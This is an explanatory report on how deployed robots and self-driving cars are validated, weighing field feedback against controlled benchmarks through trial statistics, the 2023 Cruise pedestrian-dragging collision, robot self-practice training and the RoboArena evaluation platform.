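# Field feedback and benchmarks in validating deployed robots and self-driving vehicles

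## What validation means for a robot or a self-driving car

Validation means showing that a system is fit for its real use. A robot or a self-driving car may work in a warehouse, in a home or on a public road, where objects, weather and people vary in ways that developers do not control. Developers draw evidence partly from tests they set up and partly from records of how the machine performs in use, but they disagree about how much weight each deserves.

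A robot whose policy (the learned program that turns its sensor readings into actions) succeeds in 95% of laboratory trials would, at that rate, fail fifty times a day in a warehouse that used it a thousand times a day. This is the figure in the title of *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay by an investor at the venture firm Airtree. Each failure sends a person across the floor to sort it out, and over a twenty-hour working day that means a stoppage every 24 minutes on average. According to the essay, warehouses want 99.9% success, which would mean one stoppage a day.

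Raising the success rate from 95% to 99.9% cuts the failure rate, the share of uses that go wrong, from 50 in a thousand to 1 in a thousand. When success rates are already high, the failure rate is the more useful number because it tracks the work left for people. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point of success but removes nine in ten failures.

The calculation also treats the 95% as the robot's true success rate. If that figure came from 19 successes in 20 trials, the usual exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%, or from about 250 failures a day down to one. With 95 successes in 100 trials, the range narrows to between 16 and 113 failures a day. All these figures assume that the robot handles the same mix of objects in the warehouse as in the laboratory, which may well be false.

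Even so, 95% can be a good result. One global carmaker told Airtree that it would want about that figure from a simulation vendor on a first real deployment, followed by manual tuning. Progress beyond that may be slow. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Rodney Brooks (2025) states as a law of robotics that a technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. This is a rule of thumb based on his almost five decades in the field, and other roboticists may give a different figure.

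A success rate per trip hardly separates a good self-driving car from a poor one, because nearly every taxi trip ends without a crash, whoever is driving. Developers instead count crashes or other events against exposure, the amount of operation over which the events could have happened. Exposure can be measured in miles, hours or encounters of one kind, such as pedestrians met at crossings. The warehouse's thousand uses a day are also exposure.

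### Verification, validation and the conditions of use

Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which means showing that a system meets its written specification. A specification for a towel-folding robot might require it to fold a dry cotton towel in under a minute with the edges aligned to two centimetres. A robot could pass every one of those checks and still be useless to a laundry whose towels arrive damp, and verification would not reveal the problem because the specification covers only dry towels. *Fifty Failures a Day* describes a similar real case, in which a customer's robot calibration collapsed because the coating on a sensor lens had changed, a detail few people would think to include in a specification.

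Fitness for use also depends on the conditions of use. In road transport, an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, without relying on a human driver. Those conditions of place, road type, speed and weather make up its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD can be very small. Under the European Commission's amended rules for approving automated vehicles, for example, automated valet parking is an ADS feature with its own ODD. The same idea applies to robots. Vulcan, an Amazon arm that picks items from warehouse storage, works in a zone with no people, so its reliability there is not evidence of how it would behave in a crowded aisle.

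A validation result also applies to a single software release, meaning one frozen version of the code and the trained policy that a developer puts into service. Developers retrain policies and ship new releases, and a test of an old release is, strictly speaking, evidence only about that release.

### The range of tests

Developers test robots and self-driving cars in settings that range from replayed recordings to unattended work among the public. Testers have less control over what happens in more realistic settings.

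Scoring a policy against recorded logs is the cheapest method. The developer feeds the policy sensor data from, say, a car with a human at the wheel, and measures how far the policy's chosen actions lie from what the human did. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the policy's output never changes what comes next. If the policy steers half a metre too far to the left, the next frame still shows the car where the human put it. The only element of chance is which situations the recording crew happened to meet. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay by a robotics researcher, rejects offline datasets as a way of evaluating robots, on the ground that small errors build up over a task and a good policy recovers from them. Neither can happen in a recording, so the tester cannot compute a task success rate. Log replay still has narrower uses, such as checking whether a new release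 misses a pedestrian that the old one found.

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the situation it then has to handle. Simulation is the cheap way to run one. The developer fixes the starting positions, the physics, the rules by which other road users behave and the seed of the random-number generator, and can then run two releases through an identical wet junction. Only the conditions the developer chooses to change, such as friction or lighting, vary. The test cannot include anything that the simulator leaves out.

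Robot simulation is weakest at modelling contact. Exact equations for touching, gripping and slipping are too hard to solve, so MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research, lets simulated objects sink slightly into one another. According to *Fifty Failures a Day*, a developer can faithfully rebuild a logged failure of geometry or layout in simulation, but can only approximate a failure of contact. Simulated cardboard may match the real sheet to the millimetre and still not stick the way the real one did. Each simulated task also takes labour to build, since somebody has to set the masses and friction and define success. After that, each run takes very little extra work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that surveyed robot capabilities task by task, describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison of a pretrained model with policies trained for single tasks. The comparison used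 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, or about 26 simulated runs for each real one.

Trials on a closed track or in a laboratory involve real physics, but the tester still chooses the site, the objects and the script, including the moment when a dummy pedestrian steps out. The tester does not control sensor noise, motor heat, the grip of a tyre on damp asphalt or small differences in how somebody puts the objects back between trials. Having to put the objects back is a large part of why such trials are slow and expensive. The trials also test the machine together with its policy, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that sensor placement, motor type or play in the joints often matters more to the task than the algorithm does. A laboratory score therefore describes one policy on one robot. The humanoid maker Figure, for instance, claimed 95% accuracy for its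 robot in an hour of uncut video that showed it sorting packages from a conveyor belt. Epoch AI adds that the robot was roughly four times slower than an average worker and that Figure showed no other package types.

In supervised operation, the system runs where it will be used, with a person ready to take over. On public roads, that person usually sits in the vehicle. *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, from the engineering standards body SAE, covers the training of these fallback test drivers and the road tests, but not closed-course testing. The developer sets the route, hours, software release and rule for taking over, but cannot control the traffic or weather.

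Supervision makes test results a little less reliable. When the driver takes over, the developer can't see what would have happened and has to estimate whether the system would have recovered. A nervous driver will also take over more often than a relaxed one with the same software. The equivalent for robots is teleoperation, in which a person controls the machine directly from a distance. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. Those months count as field experience, but they are weak evidence that the robots could have done the shifts alone.

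In unsupervised operation, the developer controls only the operational design domain (ODD) and the software release. Nobody stands by to correct the machine when it makes a mistake, though it may still ask for help, as Vulcan does with the rare item it cannot handle. The developer therefore sees the real outcome, with customers and bystanders present. A rare situation may take months to occur, and the developer cannot repeat it on demand.

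Success rates from trials and commercial service can also measure different things. DYNA Robotics ran its folding robot for 24 hours on more than 850 napkins, with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. In three months of commercial service for ten laundry clients, its robot folded over 200,000 towels, and 99% passed on quality. About 2,000 towels failed, or about two per client per day. The napkin figure measures whether the robot completed the task, and the towel figure measures whether the result was good enough to accept, so the 0.4-point difference does not show a drop in performance from trial to service.

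### Where robots and robotaxis work in 2026

Field evidence comes only from machines in use, and hardly any robots are deployed for many tasks. Epoch AI graded fourteen tasks on a five-step scale. It excluded robots that follow scripts or that people control remotely, and therefore most industrial robots in service.

| Stage | Tasks that Epoch AI placed there |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
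| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |

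Epoch AI uses "validated" in the middle row more loosely than this report uses "validation". It means that robots have shown most of the required skills in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, so deployment is worth considering.

Navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. Household tasks that involve handling objects don't tolerate such errors, and homes can't be arranged around a robot. Outside laundry and tidying, few tests have checked whether robots can work with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar rooms.

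There is little public data on failures, even for tasks that robots already do in production. Epoch AI puts warehouse reliability at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. For underwater vehicles, it found no official reliability figures and inferred a rate well above 99% from several years of sustained commercial use. That inference is reasonable, though customers might also keep using a vehicle that fails more often if the alternative is a human diver. Companies tend to report how much work their robots have done but not how often they failed. Chef Robotics counts more than 100 million food servings, and Figure says its humanoid fed sheet metal for more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant in South Carolina. BMW describes that trial as a successful pilot but not yet as a proven business case.

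Robotaxis are further along than household robots. Epoch AI did not grade robotaxis as a separate task, but it describes self-driving cars as widely deployed, within geographical limits and sometimes with human monitoring. The US operator Waymo has driven enough miles without a human at the wheel to publish crash statistics, and nobody can yet publish comparable safety statistics for a household robot.

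### Three views of what validation should rest on

Road regulators have so far asked for several kinds of evidence. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that its system performs at least as well as a competent human driver, and must then monitor and report its performance in service. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary of the draft by the US road safety agency NHTSA, also lists a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

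UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month. The version under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement will take longer, because member countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026). More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it.

Combining different kinds of evidence still leaves open which should count most when they conflict, and there are three views on this. Advocates of field feedback want validation based on records of real operation, which developers use to find faults and change the system. Advocates of controlled benchmarks want it based on fixed tasks or scenarios with a scoring rule, so that every system and release faces the same conditions. Advocates of the safety case want the developer to argue before release that the system is acceptably safe, and then to check the argument's claims against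 measurements in service.

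## The case for relying on field feedback

Small errors build up when a robot runs a policy it learned by imitating people. Each error leaves the robot in a situation slightly unlike those in its training data, where a larger error is more likely. Physical Intelligence builds general-purpose control models for robots, and its announcement of one such model, *π*0.6* (2025), argues for letting the robot run and training it to "fix the mistakes that it actually makes in the real world". Nobody can write those mistakes into a test beforehand, since they depend on the policy and change with each new one.

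Companies with machines in paid service make similar claims. *Fifty Failures a Day* quotes Evan Beard of the robot maker Standard Bots as saying, "We get better, faster because we are forced to interact with reality." In a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International printed in part, Tesla wrote that its customers' cars let it use "billions of miles of real-world driving data" to develop self-driving.

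Beard and the two companies discuss improving a system. To rely on field feedback for validation, advocates must also hold that a developer who has seen faults appear in service, fixed them and seen them stop has better grounds for trusting the system than a developer with a high test score. That is reasonable if the faults that matter appear in service and somebody notices them.

### What a fixed test leaves out

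A test can include only situations that somebody has thought of. *Fifty Failures a Day* mentions a shipment of cardboard whose perforations made the sheets stick together, a problem few people would think to include in a box-folding test before seeing it happen.

Tests also hold constant what the people in them do. *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, by Ando of Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, gives the example of a hospital robot that drives down a corridor well but fails in service because of lift access, staff routines and crowding. Ando also points to the people who keep a robot going, such as the engineer who restarts it or the operator who rewords its instructions after a misunderstanding. A count of completed tasks leaves out their work, and the next site may have nobody to do it.

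Hardware changes with use. Motors lag and stick in ways that engineers find hard to model, and wear alters both the lag and the sticking. A laboratory trial of a few hours on a freshly calibrated robot is too short to reveal much of this change.

Other faults arise between components that each pass their own tests. One of Ando's examples is a warehouse vehicle that never hits anything but leaves jobs unfinished because its connection to the warehouse software times out. Ando offers these examples as illustrations and reports no new measurements.

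Finally, developers tune their systems to the tests they have. Suppose a team builds ten releases that all have a true success rate of 90%, runs each through the same 100 trials and ships the one with the best score. That score will average about 94% by luck alone, but the shipped robot will still fail one time in ten. Field use gives the team trials that played no part in the choice.

### Silent testing in customers' cars

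Tesla can collect field data on new software before it controls a car. In what Tesla calls "shadow mode", the software runs in customers' cars, receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but does not operate the steering or brakes. According to Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, cars in this mode log the moments when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, for comparison with what the human did. In the usual account, given by the car-technology site 42how, a mismatch between software and driver marks the scene as an extreme case and triggers an upload. The site adds that "shadow mode" has no clear definition.

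The practice is about a decade old. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla quietly updates software to test new Autopilot features* described Tesla running the two systems in parallel without alerting drivers. In the same period, a Tesla executive told Fortune (2016) that the company's cars covered 2.26 million miles a day and that the data had already shown that Autopilot tended to hold the centre of the lane better than people did.

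Silent running is an open-loop test. It is better than replaying old recordings because the roads and traffic are current and nobody picked the route for the test. But if the silent software would have pulled out in front of a lorry and the driver waited, Tesla learns only that the two disagreed, not whether the lorry would have slowed down. The driver may also have been the one who was wrong, and when driver and software make the same mistake, there is no mismatch to log. The method is therefore good at finding scenes that engineers should look at but poor at measuring how often the new software would crash.

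### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence lets its policy control the robot, so the training data include the results of the policy's own errors. The technical paper behind the announcement, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), describes a method called RECAP for improving a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert who takes over by teleoperation when it goes wrong. People then label each attempt as a success or a failure. The developers use these attempts to train a second model, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failed attempts.

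The predictions let the developers separate good actions from bad ones within a single attempt. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, so the actions in between have an advantage of +50. If the prediction had stayed at 1,000, their advantage would be −50. The developers label an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold or if it is an expert correction, and negative otherwise. They then train the policy on all the actions, including the failures. At run time they always give the policy the positive label.

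| Task | What counted as success | Experience collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 unaided attempts | Over 90% success; successes per hour up by half |
| Folding varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 unaided attempts, 287 with corrections | Short of 90%; successes per hour more than doubled |
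| Making a double espresso | Every step within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | 414 unaided attempts, 429 with corrections | Over 90%; successes per hour more than doubled |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | Done within 600 seconds | Two rounds, each of 600 episodes plus 360 with corrections | About 90% for folding and for labelling; successes per hour doubled |

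Failures on the varied laundry and espresso tasks fell by roughly half. Box assembly got slower after the first round of training and improved only after the second. Most of the remaining box failures were attempts that ran out of time. In its announcement, Physical Intelligence claims over 90% success without mentioning that varied laundry was an exception.

Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one particular fault, in which the robot folded a T-shirt with the collar face down. They laid the shirt out in a way that often caused this. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is the paper's most direct evidence that practice can remove a known failure. The authors attribute the gain entirely to the robot's own practice, without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for what appears to be the same experiment. They also describe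 the 600 box episodes per round as unaided attempts in one place and as human demonstrations in another. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from human help.

The company used field feedback as training data. To show that the training had worked, it ran a controlled comparison on a benchmark of fixed tasks with time limits and human raters.

Later figures come from customers' sites. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, compared the same model with and without Weave's own data in its early training (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Adding the data cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry. This comparison comes close to directly measuring the value of deployment data, but Weave does not give the number of loads, and Weave and Physical Intelligence both have a stake in the result. Ultra,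 whose robots pack online orders, says that people step in when the model has trouble and that these interventions become training data for the next version.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The collision that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco exposed a fault that the company had not found in more than five million miles of driving. Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's dealings with regulators. It filed the law firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). On the evening of 2 October, a woman crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the lane beside an empty Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her, threw her into the Cruise car's path and drove off.

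*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next seconds from the investigators' material. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the command to brake came half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

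The car stopped, then moved off again a twentieth of a second later. The software had classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over out of traffic. This was a minimal risk manoeuvre, which an automated vehicle performs to reach a safe state when it cannot continue. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph until wheel slip triggered a stop. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

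Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. Each part worked roughly as designed, and the harm came from the combination of lost tracking, a misclassified impact and a mapping error that helped set off the pullover. Cruise staff told the investigators that it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. Advocates of field feedback can cite the staff's remarks as support, because engineers who think a situation absurd will not write a test for it.

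Cruise learned this lesson through a serious injury, but could have learned it more safely. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have prevented the dragging.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because the company had not told it about the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet, and in November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work and merge Cruise's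 technical teams with its own.

### From an event to a fix, and what gets lost

Field feedback works only if engineers learn about events on the street and change the system in response. This takes several steps, and developers can lose events at each one.

Field feedback depends on the machine logging the event, including sensor data, the software's labels and any human takeover. In the Cruise car, the lidar (a laser sensor) had a poor view of the area close to the bodywork, so the software misjudged where the woman was. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them. An engineer who used the software's labels to search the logs for run-over pedestrians would have missed her.

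Fleets produce too much data to upload, so developers choose what to keep by setting triggers such as a collision, hard braking, a takeover or a mismatch with the driver. Events that set off no trigger are lost, and a trigger can also save too little. Within seconds of the impact, the Cruise car sent remote staff a three-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. A 14-second clip also left out the dragging.

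At triage, people decide what happened, how serious it is and who should know. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the Cruise car while it was still pulling over. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28 a.m. A contractor's photographs of a trail of blood at the scene were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. An engineer worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved, and posted this at 3:45 a.m. Meanwhile, senior managers were correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. Some events never enter the company's triage and are instead reported by people outside it. NHTSA's file on Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians lists two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, besides two crash reports.

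Engineers next try to reproduce the event in simulation, so that they can vary it and see how broad the problem is. Cruise spent three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating similar collisions, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Failures that depend on contact, like the one with the sticky cardboard, are hard to simulate, and a team that cannot reproduce a fault may have to guess at its cause.

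A fix may cover only part of what went wrong. Cruise updated its collision detection so that, in the same crash, the car would stay still after hitting the woman. The recall describes no change to the late braking, or to the software's failure to account for the risk that the Nissan might hit her. With learned policies, the fix is usually more training data, which can disturb behaviour that already worked. Amin and colleagues restart each round of training from the original model because they found this helps avoid drift.

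Regression tests are meant to catch that kind of damage. A developer can turn logged failures into permanent simulated tests, to check that an update for pallets does not break the handling of totes, but the tests leave out failures that nobody managed to reproduce.

Developers then release the update in stages. Cruise put its update on cars with safety drivers first and planned to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting service. A small first stage catches common problems but will probably miss rare ones.

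Monitoring after release has the same difficulty with rare faults. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drives another five million miles has between a 5% and a 39% chance of having such a collision even if the fix does nothing. Five million miles without one would therefore be weak evidence that the fix had worked. Fixes for more common faults, such as those behind Waymo's school-bus recall, are easier to check.

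### What deployment data is worth

The general argument for field data is that there are too many possible situations to cover by design. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth*, an essay by a robotics writer, gives a way to count them. It takes 18 numbers to describe the position of a mobile robot with two arms, and six more for each object around it. If each number has ten possible values, one object gives 10²⁴ combinations and five objects give 10⁴⁸, which approaches the number of atoms on Earth.

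Most of those combinations will never occur, and a designer cannot tell in advance which ones will. A robot in service encounters the ones that do, and the common ones most often. A developer who fixes faults as they appear therefore works first on those that most affect customers. But how often a fault occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The Cruise collision was rare and very serious, and a developer who waits for such events to occur will find them last.

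The essay uses the same numbers to argue against relying on field data. Customers want success rates between 97% and 99.9%, and the easiest way to reach those rates is to narrow the task until little varies. Deployed robots then "will very rarely see new situations which we care about." Failures also become rarer as the robot improves. A robot with a 95% success rate fails 20 times in about 400 uses. At 99.9%, 20 failures take about 20,000 uses, or 20 days at a thousand uses a day. Xiaomi took about four months to raise the success rate on one nut-inserting task from 90.2% to 98%.

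The author makes exceptions for homes, which keep producing new situations, and for driving, a single task so valuable that endless data from it is worthwhile. Even in driving, the author argues, mileage was not enough for Tesla, which had millions of miles of data and still put drivers in its Austin robotaxis to collect interventions.

Advocates can reply that developers need not keep the routine data. Ando recommends logging failures, interventions, calibration drift and near misses as well as successful runs, and Amin and colleagues needed only a few hundred corrections per task. A larger fleet also finds rare failures sooner if its robots do similar work and share their logs. The essay's author expects growing numbers of robots to solve the problem in time.

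The objection also applies mainly to training. Ten thousand identical picks may not improve a policy, but they are still exposure, and they help to show how often the robot fails at that site. They are weak evidence of how often it will fail at the next site, where the boxes or the lighting may differ.

A developer can estimate whether a deployed system is still encountering new kinds of situation. The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of situations logged. The result is roughly the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind. If 20 of a robot's 10,000 picks were the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 0.2%, or two new kinds a day at a thousand picks a day. The estimate depends on how finely people sort the situations, and it no longer holds once the site or its stock changes.

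## The case for relying on controlled benchmarks

Field records are hard to compare. If a warehouse robot drops fewer boxes in June than in May, the June software may be better, or the warehouse may have stopped stocking the boxes the robot kept dropping. A controlled test uses the same boxes each time, so a change in the score has fewer possible causes.

Suppose a developer runs two releases of a driving system through the same 1,000 simulated scenarios, and the old release passes 920 while the new one passes 940. If each release had faced its own random draw of scenarios, this would be weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good releases would differ by 20 or more about 8% of the time. Because the scenarios are identical, the developer can compare the results case by case. Say the new release passes 25 scenarios that the old one failed, and fails 5 that the old one passed. If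 the releases were equally good, each of those 30 changes would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000. The developer can also replay the five new failures and work out what went wrong before any customer encounters them.

Controlled tests can also stage dangerous events. Collisions like Cruise's in San Francisco are too rare for a developer to check a fix by waiting for another one. On a closed track, a tester with a soft dummy and a second car can stage a simplified version many times in a week. In simulation, the tester can vary the speeds, the angle of impact and each sensor's view thousands of times. Someone has to think of a situation before they can test for it, and Cruise's engineers hadn't thought of this one. But once it has happened to one company, every developer can test for it without anyone else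 getting hurt.

Benchmarks can also test many more versions than customers can, because customers receive only the few that are released. A team may train 200 candidate policies for every one it releases. Running all 200 through 1,000 one-minute scenarios takes 200,000 minutes of simulated driving, or about 33 hours on 100 machines running at real-time speed.

### A change of mind in 2021

One robotics researcher came to favour controlled tests after working for three years on a project whose team avoided simulation and developed its system mostly on real robots. The project succeeded, but in 2021 he wrote that it had reversed his opinion, and that offline evaluation was no longer optional for people who study general-purpose robots. By offline evaluation he meant simulation and other ways of judging a policy without running it on a real robot.

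His earlier reasons for preferring real robots were practical. A real room gets messy on its own, but somebody has to program mess into a simulator. A researcher can buy a Rubik's cube, but may need weeks to build a simulated one that twists properly. And a team could hardly tell whether its simulator was any good without running the real robot.

He changed his mind because robots became more general. A robot that attempts hundreds of tasks and succeeds at each about half the time needs testing across tasks, rooms, lighting and starting positions. At a 50% success rate, 5,000 trials still leave a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a team whose changes each improve the robot by one point would need thousands of trials to test each one. He wrote that real experiments rarely came near 300 trials, which would leave a margin of 5.7 points.

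He also saw problems with the shortcuts. A single average over trials drawn at random from all the tasks can hide that the robot has lost the ability to do some of them. Trials on one task, such as baking banana bread, don't show whether the robot can still make a stir-fry. He also didn't think that silent running in a fleet, as in Tesla's shadow mode, could replace simulation.

The tools have changed since he wrote his post, but the arithmetic has not. He also expected researchers to use learned models that predict what a robot's cameras would see. Results with these models are mixed. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between such a model's scores and real-world scores for six general-purpose policies, but a strong one on a single towel-folding task after further training.

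### Why a few real trials mislead

If a laboratory tests its old policy on Monday and its new one on Tuesday, the light may have changed, someone may have bumped a camera, and a new operator may put the objects closer to the gripper when resetting the scene. An operator who knows which policy is new may also score it leniently, for example by counting an almost folded towel as folded.

These effects can be larger than the difference between the policies. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) cite work in which changes in lighting and camera position cut success rates by 30–50%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested one policy on cleaning up a spill, 50 times with a towel and mug like those in its training data and 50 times with a different towel and mug. It succeeded 80% of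 the time with the first set and 28% with the second. If the researchers had given the two sets to two copies of the same policy, one copy would have looked 52 percentage points better.

Testers can reduce this kind of bias by alternating the two policies, randomising the order and not telling the operator which one is running. The results will still vary by chance. If the new policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials (80%) and the old one in 13 of 20 (65%), the exact 95% confidence intervals are 56% to 94% for the new policy and 41% to 85% for the old one, which mostly overlap. Two equally good policies would differ by three or more successes in over a third of such comparisons. Even if the true rates are 80% and 65%, the worse policy will do at least as well as the better one nearly one time in five.

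For true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each policy is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 reflects the conventional choice of a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal policies and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 80% and 65%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 trials of each policy and 270 in all. At five minutes a trial, including the reset, that takes more than 22 hours.

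Halving the gap between two policies' success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to establish a difference. Separating 76% from 68% takes about 490 trials of each policy. Consistent with this, Snyder and colleagues ran two published policies 100 times each at putting a carrot on a plate, and none of the statistical tests found a significant difference between their success rates of 68% and 76%. Robotics researchers commonly run between 10 and 60 trials in each setting.

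Field feedback from a fleet could supply 270 trials in a morning, but the comparison would still be misleading unless the company assigned the two releases to robots or shifts at random. Random assignment would make it a controlled test at customers' sites.

### Stopping a comparison early

If 20 trials are inconclusive, running ten more and testing again raises the false-positive rate, because each test is another chance for a random difference to look significant. A tester who applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points during data collection, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between equally good policies about 14% of the time.

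Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a method called N-SCORE that lets the tester look after every round. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with a stake of 1, runs both policies once in each round and gives each a score between 0 and 1. After each round, the tester multiplies the stake by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

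Here ξ is the fraction of the stake that the tester bets, which can depend only on earlier rounds. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and call the new policy better, with at most a 5% risk of error, however many times they have checked the results.

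Suppose the tester always bets half the stake and scores each trial as 0 or 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds, halved when only the old one does, and otherwise unchanged. Eight wins without a loss are enough to reach 20. With true success rates of 92% and 56%, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 23 rounds. In the 2025 paper, Snyder and colleagues had similar real data from two versions of a towel-folding policy, which scored 92% and 56% over 50 trials each. Three tests designed for early stopping would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each version.

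N-SCORE also accepts partial credit, whereas pass-or-fail scoring gives zero both to a policy that completes 90% of a task and to one that never moves. In the best case on its developers' data, the method needed 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. It can't correct for bias in the comparison, so if the operator favours the new policy, the stake will grow even if that policy is no better.

### RoboArena

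*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) combines features of a controlled test and a field trial. It was set up at seven universities that own the same robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and several cameras on a movable table. Evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, so the tests vary much more than a fixed list would, but they compare the policies in a controlled way.

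An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks a pair at random without naming them. The evaluator arranges some objects, types an instruction and runs the first policy, then returns the objects as closely as possible to their starting positions and runs the second. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the one they preferred and explains why. The policies run on remote computers, so a company can enter one without handing over its code. Running them remotely adds a delay that is negligible for moving stationary objects, but Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that faster tasks may need the policy to run on site.

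The preferences feed a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two policies of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger policy a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded preferences most likely and ranks the policies by them. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because we learn little about which policy is better from a task that is far too hard for both.

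Their first study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. To get a reference ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 runs in all, and the researchers averaged the progress scores. They then compared this ranking with two that needed fewer runs: RoboArena's, based on the pairwise preferences alone, and one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the reference and was already good after about 100 comparisons.

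This is a fair argument for variety, but the comparison favoured RoboArena. The reference ranking came from the same tasks as the pairwise preferences, so the conventional test was judged on how well it predicted results on RoboArena's tasks. The study shows that 17 tasks were a poor guide to performance across hundreds of others, but not that either ranking would predict performance at a customer's site.

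The preferences did capture things that the scores missed. In 11% of comparisons, they didn't match the progress scores, often because both policies got equally far but one hesitated or needed several attempts. The study also found that the policies were more reliable at picking up, placing and pushing objects than at using tools or handling cloth. In the RoboArena data that Badithela and colleagues analysed, the best of the seven policies averaged only 46 points of progress out of 100, and the worst averaged 5.

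By 17 July 2026, RoboArena's public data had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 runs, according to Claru's catalogue entry, *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

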